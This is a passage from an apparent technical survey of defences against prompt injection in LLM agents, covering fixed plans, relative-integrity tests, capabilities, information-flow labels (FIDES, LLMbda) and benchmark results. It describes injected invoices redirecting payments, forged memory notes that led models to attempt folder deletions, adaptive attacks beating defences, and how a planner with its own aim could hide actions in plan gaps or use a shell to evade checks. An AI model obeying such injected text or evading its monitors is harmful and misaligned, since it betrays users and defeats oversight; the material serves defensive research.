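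In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a short program before it reads any data. To email John the schedule, the program reads the calendar, has a model without tools format it, and sends the result. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted content away from the component that plans tool calls, works this way. The calendar can still change the body of the email. Unlike a fixed list of calls, a program can contain loops and conditions. To tell all of the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, for example, the assistant has to work out who they are and write to each one, so the plan must allow for an unknown number of emails to unknown addresses. But then the data determines the recipients as well as the text, and a hostile message may be able to influence both.

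In the last three patterns, untrusted text can do harm along a permitted path, as the Nimda worm did. How much harm depends on the calls in the plan. An altered email to John may mislead him. A reply to the attacker's own email is more dangerous because the attacker is the intended recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hidden instruction could make the assistant look up confidential information and conceal it in the reply. They also warn that even if a file assistant's plan commits it only to finding and moving files, text in one file could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

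A more detailed plan leaves less room for this. If the plan names the folder to search and the folder to move files into, the harness can refuse any other folder. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving the agent access only to the tool that the current step requires. For example, an agent adding up costs should be unable to send email, even if a later step emails the total to someone.

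### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

The traditional definition of integrity is too strict for these agents. It requires that untrusted inputs have no influence on trusted outputs, but an agent that pays bills has to use the amount on an invoice written by an outsider. A list of permitted influences for each task would be hard to maintain because users give agents new tasks all the time.

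*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) replaces the list with a comparison. Two agents run the same plan under the same monitor. The real agent's model may obey instructions hidden in untrusted text, and the attacker chooses which text it obeys and when. The reference agent's model also reads untrusted text but uses it only as data. Anything an attacker can achieve against only the real agent is due to the injection.

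The paper applies this comparison to leaks. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same text but observes different things because the user's private data differs. The agent has relative security if, for every leak in the agent, the reference has a leak of the same private data, possibly in response to different attacker text.

Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an email orders the agent to send the calendar and it does, the agent still passes, because the reference would have sent the same calendar in reply to a genuine meeting request. If the agent also holds a private reset code and an injection makes it send the code, the agent fails, because no email would make the reference send the code.

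An injection can also do damage without revealing anything, for example by making the agent pay the wrong person. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, therefore adds a test called relative integrity, which compares what the two agents do. For each run τ, let *TE*(τ) be the list, in order, of the trusted inputs that the agent receives and the effects it causes. Trusted inputs include the user's request, and effects are the tool calls that the monitor allows. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the agent pays Bob £100, and the user then sends a cancellation, the list is

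*TE*(τ) = [task, pay(Bob, £100), cancel]

The invoice doesn't appear in it, because the invoice is untrusted. Let *T*(τ) be the trusted inputs alone, in this case [task, cancel].

Now suppose that two runs of the real agent have the same trusted inputs but different lists. Something other than the trusted inputs must have made the difference, and normally that is the attacker's text. The agent has relative integrity if the reference can produce both lists, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs but reading any untrusted text. In symbols, let *A* be the completed runs of the real agent and *R* those of the reference, and let ρ ≈ τ mean that ρ and τ start with the same memory and trusted inputs. Then for all τ₁, τ₂ ∈ *A*,

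*T*(τ₁) = *T*(τ₂) ∧ *TE*(τ₁) ≠ *TE*(τ₂) ⇒ ∃ρ₁, ρ₂ ∈ *R* : ρ₁ ≈ τ₁ ∧ ρ₂ ≈ τ₂ ∧ *TE*(ρ₁) = *TE*(τ₁) ∧ *TE*(ρ₂) = *TE*(τ₂)

Dongol illustrates the definition with an agent whose task is to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The plan makes one payment, with the payee and amount taken from the invoice. The table shows four versions of the invoice, assuming a bill of £100 and an agent that obeys whatever it reads.

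| The invoice | What the agent does | Can the reference do the same? | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an ordinary bill | Pays Bob £100 | Yes, from the same invoice | Accepts |
| Adds an order to change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory £100 | Yes, from an invoice that names Mallory as payee | Accepts |
| Adds an order to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Makes two payments | No, because the plan makes only one | Rejects |
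| Adds an order to delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays Bob £100 and deletes the email | No, because the plan deletes nothing | Rejects |

In the second case, the agent has relative integrity even though Mallory gets Bob's money, because the test measures only whether obeying untrusted text makes the agent any worse than its plan. Anyone who can add an order to the invoice could instead have put Mallory's name in the payee field, and the reference would have paid her without obeying any order. The weakness is in the plan, which relies on the invoice to name the payee, and Dongol argues that it should be fixed there.

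The order of events matters too. Suppose that in a normal run the agent pays Bob and the user cancels afterwards, as in the list above. An injection could delay the payment until after the cancellation. A reference that respects cancellations can't produce a list in that order, so the agent fails, even though its trusted inputs and payment are the same as in the normal run.

A system can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, one bill contains an injected instruction to pay the attacker as well. The extra payment reveals nothing private, so relative security holds, but relative integrity fails for the same reason as with the third invoice. The dual LLM pattern can have the opposite weakness. An injection can't add a call, but it can make the quarantined model copy the user's private notes into an answer the plan was already going to send. Relative integrity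 still holds, because the reference would send the same answer if an honest email contained that text, but relative security fails because the reference never reveals the notes. The body of John's email is open to the same abuse.

Even passing both tests isn't always enough. Dongol describes a support desk where the plan uses a quarantined model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and sends the order details if the model's answer is yes. An attacker who doesn't know the credential writes an email claiming that the desk has already verified it, and the model answers yes. Relative security holds because the reference also lets an attacker find out whether a guessed credential is correct. Relative integrity holds because an honest customer with the right credential would get the same reply. But each test can use a different email as the reference's input. With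 the reference, any one email can get the order details for at most one credential, while the attacker's email works whatever the right credential is.

Dongol defines relative robustness to catch such cases. It requires relative integrity and, for every leak, a pair of reference runs that reproduce the leak and the lists of trusted inputs and effects. The problem occurs in data from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard accounts with prompts that contain a secret code. One 18-character input that only claimed to be the correct password opened 43 accounts, which used 36 different codes. Dongol selected these accounts because the input worked on them, so they don't show how common the weakness is. The remedy is to have the model extract the credential from the email and ordinary code compare it with the real one.

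A stricter monitor can satisfy all three tests. Dongol proves that it is enough to withdraw every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restore them. The proof, checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, covers every plan in a small planning language. It assumes that each obeyed instruction leads to a single tool call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. Withdrawing the tools later can be unsafe, because if the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, an injection in the email can make it send the secret first.

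Restricting the agent can make it much less useful. An agent that loses its payment tool when it opens an invoice can't pay the invoice. If the monitor instead allows payments only to the user's known billers, the agent can pay legitimate bills but can't send money to an attacker's account, although an injection could still make it pay a known biller twice. None of the three tests measures usefulness, because the reference works under the same monitor and loses the same abilities.

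The proofs also depend on how the agent is deployed. Dongol requires that all tool calls and untrusted reads go through the monitor, and that attackers can't write to any source the plan treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is therefore untrusted. If a developer labels it as trusted anyway, the monitor won't withdraw any tools when the agent reads it.

### A planner with an aim of its own

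All of these guarantees assume an honest planner. Dongol treats the plan as a trusted part of the system and leaves the planner's correctness out of scope. Suppose a dishonest planner deliberately writes a payment to Mallory into the plan alongside one to Bob. The real agent and the reference run the same plan and make both payments, so their lists match and the agent passes.

Dongol discusses a related agent that pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of what the invoice says, and classes this as a bug rather than a vulnerability because no outside text causes the extra payment. A stricter version of relative integrity requires the reference agent to match every run, including those that untrusted text could not have changed. It would reject this agent if the reference agent paid only Bob, but it doesn't help when both agents run a plan that includes the extra payment. Someone other than the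 planner would then have to supply an honest plan for comparison.

Control-flow integrity has the same limit. A program written to steal files passes all its own checks, because the theft is in its graph.

If the harness makes only the calls in a fixed plan, a dishonest planner has to write its intentions into that plan in a usable form. A payment to Mallory, for example, has to appear there before any money moves. This makes the payment visible, but the harness won't block it unless something else checks the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an optional verifier that inspects the plan before the agent starts. The verifier can be a person, another model or a program that applies fixed rules. If it is a model, they advise giving it a different prompt from the planner's or using a different model, so it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. They also cite ACE, which checks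 each plan against fixed policies, such as which information may go where, before carrying it out.

A verifier that checks the whole plan can apply a rule, such as the one against sending messages after reading a secret, before any call happens. The agent then doesn't have to stop halfway through a task, as it might with step-by-step monitoring. However, the verifier can check only what the plan specifies. The body of the email to John is blank until the agent has read the calendar, and a step that runs a script doesn't show what the script does. A deceptive planner could hide something in these gaps, or choose steps that all look plausible for the task. Honest planners leave gaps too, so a verifier can't treat every gap as suspicious.

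If the harness strictly enforces the plan, it refuses every unplanned call from the models that carry it out, whether the idea came from an injection or from the model itself. Dongol's proof about withdrawing tools gives less protection against a model with its own aim, because it assumes that the model departs from the plan only after reading untrusted text and at times that don't depend on what it finds. A model with its own aim could act before the first untrusted read, while it still has all its tools, or wait until it finds something valuable. Many agents also use a single model to both write the plan and carry it out.

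### Tasks that no fixed plan fits

Sometimes the next step depends on what the agent finds. Costa and colleagues give a precise definition of such tasks. A task consists of a user's request, a set of tools and a set *D* of possible starting states for the stored data, such as different inboxes. For each starting state *d*, let *S*(*d*) contain every sequence of tool calls and a final reply that completes the task. The task is data independent if

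⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over all *d* ∈ *D*

At least one sequence must work whatever the data turns out to be. If none does, the task is data dependent.

They count sending the three newest emails to a colleague as data independent, because the agent can pass the emails on by name without the planner seeing what they contain. Reading the three newest emails and creating a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting is data dependent. The agent should create the event only if it finds a request, so no single sequence of actions is right for every inbox.

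Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by this definition. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks are data dependent, compared with 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. A fixed list of calls therefore gives up much more usefulness on some types of work than on others. Many of the data-independent tasks, including all of those in the travel setting, need a model to summarise or extract text along the way.

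A plan with a condition can handle the meeting request. The planner writes both branches in advance, and a quarantined model chooses between them by answering yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model also extracts the event's details. A hostile email can still make the agent create an unwanted event, but so could an ordinary meeting request, and the email can't start any action outside the two branches. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, restricts the quarantined model's answer in this way but lets the planner choose the next call after seeing that answer.

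Fixing the plan in advance works only if the planner can foresee the branches. Costa and colleagues mention a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, and many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In these cases, the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the data. Alice's request to set up a software repository is similar, because the steps depend on the guide the assistant finds. A plan written before the assistant reads the guide either omits some of those steps or includes a step to follow any instructions in the guide, which gives Eve back the control that fixing the plan was meant to remove.

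Agents can also revise their plans as they go. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this for recovering from errors, since an agent that can't depart from a flawed plan will fail. But if the planner reads a web page or an error message that an outsider could have written, untrusted text can influence the new plan. The harness can prevent this by reporting to the planner only that a step failed, though the planner may then lack the information it needs to find another way.

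Protecting an agent from injections can deprive it of useful information. In the safest design for coding agents that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. The conversion probably removes any injection, but it also removes the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. A database agent has a similar problem if its model never sees the results of its queries, because the model can't check whether they answer the user's question or decide whether to try a different query.

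Most coding agents, including Codex, don't work from a fixed plan. Dongol excludes such agents from the analysis because, without a plan made before the first untrusted read, there is no reference agent to compare them with. Their harness has to decide whether to allow each call when the model makes it, often after the model has read untrusted text.

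## Capabilities and labels that limit what each action may do

Research on operating systems offers two tools for judging an agent's calls one at a time. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it, so a program without the token can't access the resource. Information-flow labels record how secret or how trustworthy each piece of data is, so the harness can refuse a call that would send a secret to the wrong person or that an outsider's text may have prompted.

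### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a fault at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare stored its compiler, the program that translates users' code for the machine, in a folder called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in the same folder, so Tymshare let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

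SYSX also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler had permission only so that it could record its statistics. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy, because someone else can get it to use its legitimate authority for their purpose. The compiler drew authority from both the user and Tymshare, and when it tried to open a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use.

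Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

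With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a token for the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a token for the file that should receive it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it, so the compiler wouldn't need to check anything.

An agent that obeys an injected instruction is a confused deputy too. It has the user's permission to send email to anyone, so when an outsider's text supplies the address, the mail server receives a normal-looking request that the agent has the authority to make.

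### Authority that a program always has

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that both copy a file. In the first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user passes two file names to the copying program as text. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In the second, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes the program two numbers that stand for the open files. The program could do this job with no other access, although on today's systems it still runs with all the user's permissions.

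Security engineers call permissions a program holds at all times "ambient authority". In the example of Alice's coding assistant, Eve's hook could read Alice's private key because every program Alice starts can read all her files. If the hook had received only a token for the project folder, it could have checked the code's formatting but could not have read the key or opened a network connection.

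Miller and Shapiro trace capabilities to a 1966 design by Dennis and Van Horn for computers that ran many users' programs at once. The supervisor keeps a list of capabilities for each computation, and a program refers to an entry by its number. It can't add an entry by making up a number. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a process can copy a capability to the list of a process it has created, choose what rights go with it, and later delete it.

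Access lists, which record who may use each file, work differently from capabilities, although they appear to hold the same information in a different arrangement. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that the system stores an access list with the file, so a program must name the file by some separate means, and the system looks up the program's authority afterwards. Hardy's compiler failed because of this separation. Access lists also usually refer to whole user accounts, because administrators can't keep up with programs that constantly start and stop. Capability systems treat each running program separately, so an agent and a script it starts can hold different tokens.

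### Watching where tokens go

In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program can have a capability only if it started with it, received it in a message, or got it by creating something new. To send a capability, a program must hold both that capability and one for contacting the recipient. A designer can draw the programs and resources as points and the capabilities as arrows between them. If no chain of arrows connects an agent to the payment system, nothing the agent does can lead to a payment. This does not depend on the agent's motives, so it applies equally to a misled model and to one with a harmful aim of its own.

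Capabilities create chokepoints because every action on a resource needs a token. A designer who controls where tokens are granted and used therefore controls every route to that resource.

Miller and colleagues show how to take access back. Suppose a user wants to lend an agent a calendar for an afternoon. The user gives the agent a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes messages on to the calendar, rather than one for the calendar itself. The user also keeps a second capability that switches the forwarder off. Switching it off ends the agent's access, along with that of any helper agent it has shared the access with. A forwarder can also inspect each message before passing it on, which makes it a small reference monitor for one resource.

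The drawing must include everything the agent can communicate with. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can get other programs to do. The agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI had no permission to use the internet but had authority to reach it through the package service. The model leaves out covert channels, which carry information through things not meant for communication, such as the time a program takes to respond.

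Capabilities don't protect plain information. In Miller and Shapiro's model, any program that can work out a number may use it, whether the number is 3 or someone's private key. Language models work entirely in text, so a model that has read a password can copy it into any message it is allowed to send. The harness therefore has to keep passwords and tokens itself and let the model refer to them by name.

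An agent may also have good reason to hold one capability for reading a mailbox and another for sending email. Neither capability can restrict which of the messages the agent reads may go into the messages it sends, but labels can.

### How FIDES tracks and hides data

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be "secret", "public", or a list of the people who may read the data.

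When the agent combines data, FIDES joins the labels, an operation written ⊔. The result is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both gets the label

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ⊔ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

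FIDES takes the cautious approach of giving a model's output the joined label of everything the model has read. In a simple agent, one untrusted email would therefore make the rest of the conversation untrusted and block every later action that requires trust. FIDES avoids this by keeping such data out of the conversation. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. FIDES could handle it as follows:

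1. The model requests the emails. Software around the mail tool labels the text of each email as untrusted and lists its sender and recipients as the permitted readers.
2. The harness compares these labels with the conversation's label. It stores any text that would make the conversation less trusted in a variable, and shows the model only the variable's name. Everything else stays visible.
3. The model asks a quarantined model to summarise the contents of the variable. The harness stores the summary in a new variable with the joined label.
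4. The model requests a message to the manager and gives the name of the new variable as the text.
5. The harness replaces the name with the summary and checks the call against its policy before running it.

The policy can contain two rules. The first is that the agent may take a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted. A developer can relax this rule for particular arguments, for example by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient's address. The second is that the harness allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

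In the example, the relaxed first rule allows the message because the model chose the call and the recipient after seeing only the user's request. The second rule allows it only if the manager was a sender or recipient of every email in the summary. Otherwise the harness blocks the message, even though the user asked for it. A developer could drop the second rule and treat any disclosure that follows from trusted data as intentional, but that would remove the rule that still restrains a model with its own aim. The second rule alone would limit who sees which data, but it wouldn't stop an injection from causing other harmful actions.

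When the next step depends on what a variable contains, the model can open the variable, which gives the conversation the variable's label, or ask the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format. FIDES can include the format in the label, ordered by how much information each format can carry:

yes or no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

The policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text. Each answer gives an outsider at most one bit of influence, but ten answers can give ten bits. Even one bit can be enough to cause harm. In Dongol's support-desk example, the attacker needed only a "yes" from the quarantined model.

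### What the checks stopped and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with a planted instruction written with knowledge of the agent's tools. After inspecting the apparent successes by hand, they counted 152 real ones against a basic agent running GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES, both without policy checks. With the checks on, there were none against either. The policy checks alone therefore stopped these attacks, but FIDES is more useful than the basic agent while they are on. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

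| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the difference was 16 points. The basic agent did better only on travel tasks, where the policy lets many tools run on untrusted data as long as no secrets leak.

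With the checks off, hiding data in variables lowered GPT-4o's score by 23.7 points but o1's by only 6.3. GPT-4o often confused variable names or didn't query the quarantined model when it should have. Both models date from 2024, so the drop is probably smaller with a current model.

The result of zero successful attacks depends on how the researchers set up the test. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company deploying an agent has no such list of future attacks. The researchers also didn't count attacks that changed only the text of a message without changing the agent's calls or leaking a secret, so a false summary for the manager wouldn't count. The version they tested didn't restrict the quarantined model's answers to a fixed format, so the results don't show how safe that feature is.

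Labels can also be missing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default.

An agent can also follow every label rule and still act unwisely. In one banking task, the user asked FIDES to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The harness had hidden the transaction descriptions because outsiders could have written them. The model decided that a large transaction was suspicious and changed the password without reading the transaction's description, and AgentDojo counted the task as a success.

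### Tying a call to what the user asked for

FIDES's labels record where data came from but not what the user has authorized. Two later systems add authorization by giving the agent capabilities for particular actions.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) starts from a coding agent that reads the log of a failed software test. The log is a good source for the name of the file that failed but a bad one for whether someone has approved a change. An agent could copy both into the same tool call. The paper's system, CXI, therefore requires separate authority for each sensitive part of a call. A trusted checker can approve a file name from the log, but only for use as a file name, and the log can't supply an approval at all.

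CXI also requires authority for the exact effect of any text that can change how a system behaves, such as a patch or a database command. Making the call requires a single-use capability, which prevents text in a log from causing the agent to repeat an action that was right the first time. All these permissions refer to one fixed description of the action, so the agent can't use a permission from one call in another.

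Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding tasks and found no action that went through without the required authority. The agent completed 231 of the tasks safely. The tests don't cover CXI's assumption that the checkers approve the right effects, and a patch with valid authority can still be bad.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that approving a tool before installation isn't enough, and that the harness has to check each call once its actual contents are known. Its example is an email add-on that consists of code and written instructions for the model. One version of the instructions tells the model to use a fixed template, and another tells it to copy a password into the message, but the code is the same in both. If a review can't tell the two versions apart, it has to treat them alike, and approving both would let the leak through. The paper proves this as a theorem.

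PACE turns the user's request into capabilities before the agent starts. Each capability has limits on its purpose, resource, arguments, budget, expiry time and how far the agent may pass it on. PACE creates the capabilities from the user's request alone, so nothing the model writes can widen them. Before each call, PACE checks whether the capabilities cover the call's effects and whether secret or untrusted data could have flowed into the call.

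On eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for the lowest in 14. In the worst group of AgentDojo attacks, 8.1% still succeeded with GPT-5.6 Luna.

They also switched parts of PACE on and off on a smaller set of AgentDojo cases, using the model Qwen-3.8-27B. With no defence, 37.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 76.8% of tasks. The data-flow check alone stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 13.6% of tasks. The check against the user's request also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 64.6% of tasks.

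PACE's proofs apply to a stricter version than the one the researchers tested. When the data-flow check blocks a call that the user's request covers, the tested version can restore it. This explains much of that version's usefulness, but the proof about data flow doesn't apply to the restored calls.

### Privilege rules and the trouble with fixed tests

Progent applies the principle of least privilege to each tool call. A language model writes a set of rules, and ordinary software checks every call against them. A rule might allow payments only to the user's landlord. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, so developers don't have to rebuild the agent. *Adaptive Evaluation* cites results from Progent's developers in which it reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB.

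Figures like these come from fixed sets of attacks, most of which predate the defence and so were not designed to exploit its weaknesses. *Adaptive Evaluation* reviews an earlier generation of defences, which trained models to ignore injections or used detectors to find them. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were close to zero. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically against twelve of them, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the twelve.

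Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed, even without a complete way around the defence. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, also cited in *Adaptive Evaluation*, injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A benchmark that runs each attack once would produce only the first figure.

Defences that check actions may withstand attacks better than detectors do, because rewording an injection can fool a detector but can't change a rule that forbids payments to strangers. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, or influence whatever writes the rules or assigns the labels. A fixed set of attacks tests neither method unless it happens to include such a case.

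*Adaptive Evaluation* tested this on a small scale by running Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Averaged over three runs, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then designed an attack to get past Progent, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but the attack did worse than the ones it was meant to improve on, so it wasn't a demanding test. The researchers used a single handwritten template and didn't try automated methods that optimise an attack using the model's internals. A weak model may also fail to carry out complicated attacks that a stronger one would complete.

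Li, Wang and colleagues tested PACE with a search that adapted its attacks to the defence, making up to 50 attempts on each of 30 targets. The search reached 21 targets when the agent had no defence and none when PACE was on. With only 30 targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

Results also vary between benchmarks. When the same researchers ran Progent on PASB, a benchmark made by a different team from AgentDojo's, the worst group of attacks succeeded 80.0% of the time with Qwen-3.8-27B, compared with 85.0% for an undefended agent. The researchers were testing a competitor's system, and Progent's performance depends on the rules it has. Even so, the gap between this result and the 1.0% on AgentDojo shows that a result from one benchmark is a poor guide to how well a defence will work in a new setting.

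Results also depend on how researchers count successes. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) gave 29 models a file-deletion tool and a stored note telling them to preserve the files. By the counting rule chosen in advance, the models tried to delete the protected folder in 1.21% of 14,294 trials. The rate rises to 12.9% if attempts on a folder containing the protected one also count, and to 20.2% if any deletion attempt counts.

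### Information carried by the path not taken

The room booking that hinted at the size of the layoffs is an implicit flow, in which a program reveals a secret through what it does or doesn't do, without copying it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, adapt a classic example in which a program reveals whether a secret bank balance is high. The program starts with two public switches, A and B, both on. Suppose the system marks a switch as secret only when the program changes it in a step that depends on secret data.

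| Step | If the balance is high | If the balance is low |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is high, turn A off | A is off and secret | A stays on and public |
| If A is on, turn B off | B stays on and public | B is off and public |
| If B is on, send an email | The program sends it | The program sends nothing |

When the balance is high, the program skips the second step, so the system never changes B's label from public. Yet anyone who receives the email learns that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, whose designers had blocked the more obvious version, in which the program checks the balance and sends the email directly.

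They also found that CaMeL's refusals can leak secrets. If the monitor stops a program because of a secret, the refusal reveals something about that secret. One refusal reveals very little, but CaMeL can rerun a failed program from a loop that its labels don't cover. Over many runs, the refusals could reveal the whole secret.

Costa and colleagues deliberately exclude implicit flows from FIDES's guarantee because they judged that preventing them would be too restrictive. FIDES would have to block almost every outwardly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

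Garby and colleagues take the stricter approach in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. The harness, the program that runs this language, labels every value and the conversation. If a step depends on a secret, the harness stops that step from adding anything to a public conversation. This rule could halt the agent, so a program can copy the conversation, work with the secret in the copy, and then discard the copy. The result keeps its secret label, but the main conversation stays public.

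They prove that this prevents both direct and implicit leaks, apart from what an observer can learn from a run that stops early or never finishes. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets. For each outcome *q* that an observer without access to the secrets could see, let *μ*(*q*) be its probability in the first run and *ν*(*q*) its probability in the second. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the probabilities that each run fails to finish. Then

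½ Σ |*μ*(*q*) − *ν*(*q*)| ≤ ½ (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

If both runs always finish, the right-hand side is zero and the observer learns nothing. If one fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, the difference is at most 3%. The researchers checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running.

The theorem doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write, so its limit on leaks applies to a model pursuing its own aim as well as to a misled one, provided the labels are right and every tool checks them. The theorem doesn't rule out harm that involves no secrets, such as deleting a public file.

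On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and turning those checks on halved the number CaMeL completed. These results cover only one of the benchmark's four settings. The two successful attacks are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that labels follow the data, because the developer still decides what each tool should allow.

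### Misusing authority that someone properly granted

A capability proves that its holder may take an action, but not that the action is a good idea. Leong tested this with agents that manage files and keep notes in a memory that others can write to. In one experiment, a forged note in the memory contained a claim of special authority and an order to delete a project folder. When their instructions didn't forbid the deletion, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it in all 150 trials. The text of a note doesn't show whether its claim to authority is genuine.

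Leong then put a monitor outside the model. It accepted only notes with a valid digital signature, and the agent could delete files only in a folder for which it had a token. The monitor rejected all 750 notes that were unsigned, forged, altered or reused. In the other 600 trials, the agent tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, but no file outside it was lost. In 34 of those attempts, the path appeared to be inside the folder but led outside it through a link, so a monitor that checked only the text of the path would have allowed them.

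Leong describes these results as a test that the checks work as designed, since a correct signature check will always reject an unsigned note. The results don't show how well the monitor would withstand an attacker looking for mistakes in its code. A separate set of 473 attacks exposed one such mistake, which Leong fixed.

Inside the permitted folder, however, a component with a valid token got the agent to delete files in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor worked correctly each time, because the request was genuine and the token covered the files, but it had no information about whether anyone wanted them deleted.

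Capabilities would have protected Hardy's compiler because the user had no right to the billing file. They help less when the holder misuses authority it legitimately has. The holder might be an honest agent acting on a bad request or a model deliberately trying to do damage, and the monitor receives the same valid token in both cases.

A designer can reduce the harm by issuing narrower tokens. A token might cover one file instead of a folder, expire when the task ends, or work only once, as in CXI. But an agent assigned to tidy a folder needs permission to delete files in it, and any token broad enough for that job also lets the agent delete the wrong files.

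## Agents that run code: checking effects at the system boundary

A token for deleting files in one folder restricts an agent only if the agent has no other way to delete files. An agent with a shell, the program that runs typed commands, has many other ways, such as a delete command, a script it has just written, or a program it has downloaded. A check on tool calls receives the same kind of request each time, a call to the shell with some text attached.

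### One permitted tool, almost any effect

Calls to a narrow tool are easy to judge. A tool for sending email takes a recipient and a body, so the harness can check the recipient against a list. A shell, or an interpreter for a language such as Python, takes text that can describe any computation. The harness has the text, but no general method can work out everything a program will do before it runs. The text may also only name another file that holds the real instructions.

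*Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents, gives the example of a rule against uploading any file that the agent copied from any server on a list and hasn't rewritten since. The rule can refer to each copy operation directly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but if the agent has only a shell, each event is a string of command text and the rule can only be approximate.

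Splitting an action over time causes the same problem. Many software projects tell agents to run the tests before committing a change, and a harness can refuse a commit command if the tests haven't run. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that this check misses a commit inside a script the agent wrote earlier, because the harness handles only the call that starts the script.

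Tool-call checks therefore provide complete mediation only if none of the agent's tools can act outside them. Hempel and colleagues describe this as an assumption about the deployment, not a property of the defence. The assumption can fail without ill intent on the agent's part, as when Alice's assistant installed Eve's hook without trying to avoid a check. A model with its own aim could choose the shell because the check doesn't cover what happens inside it.

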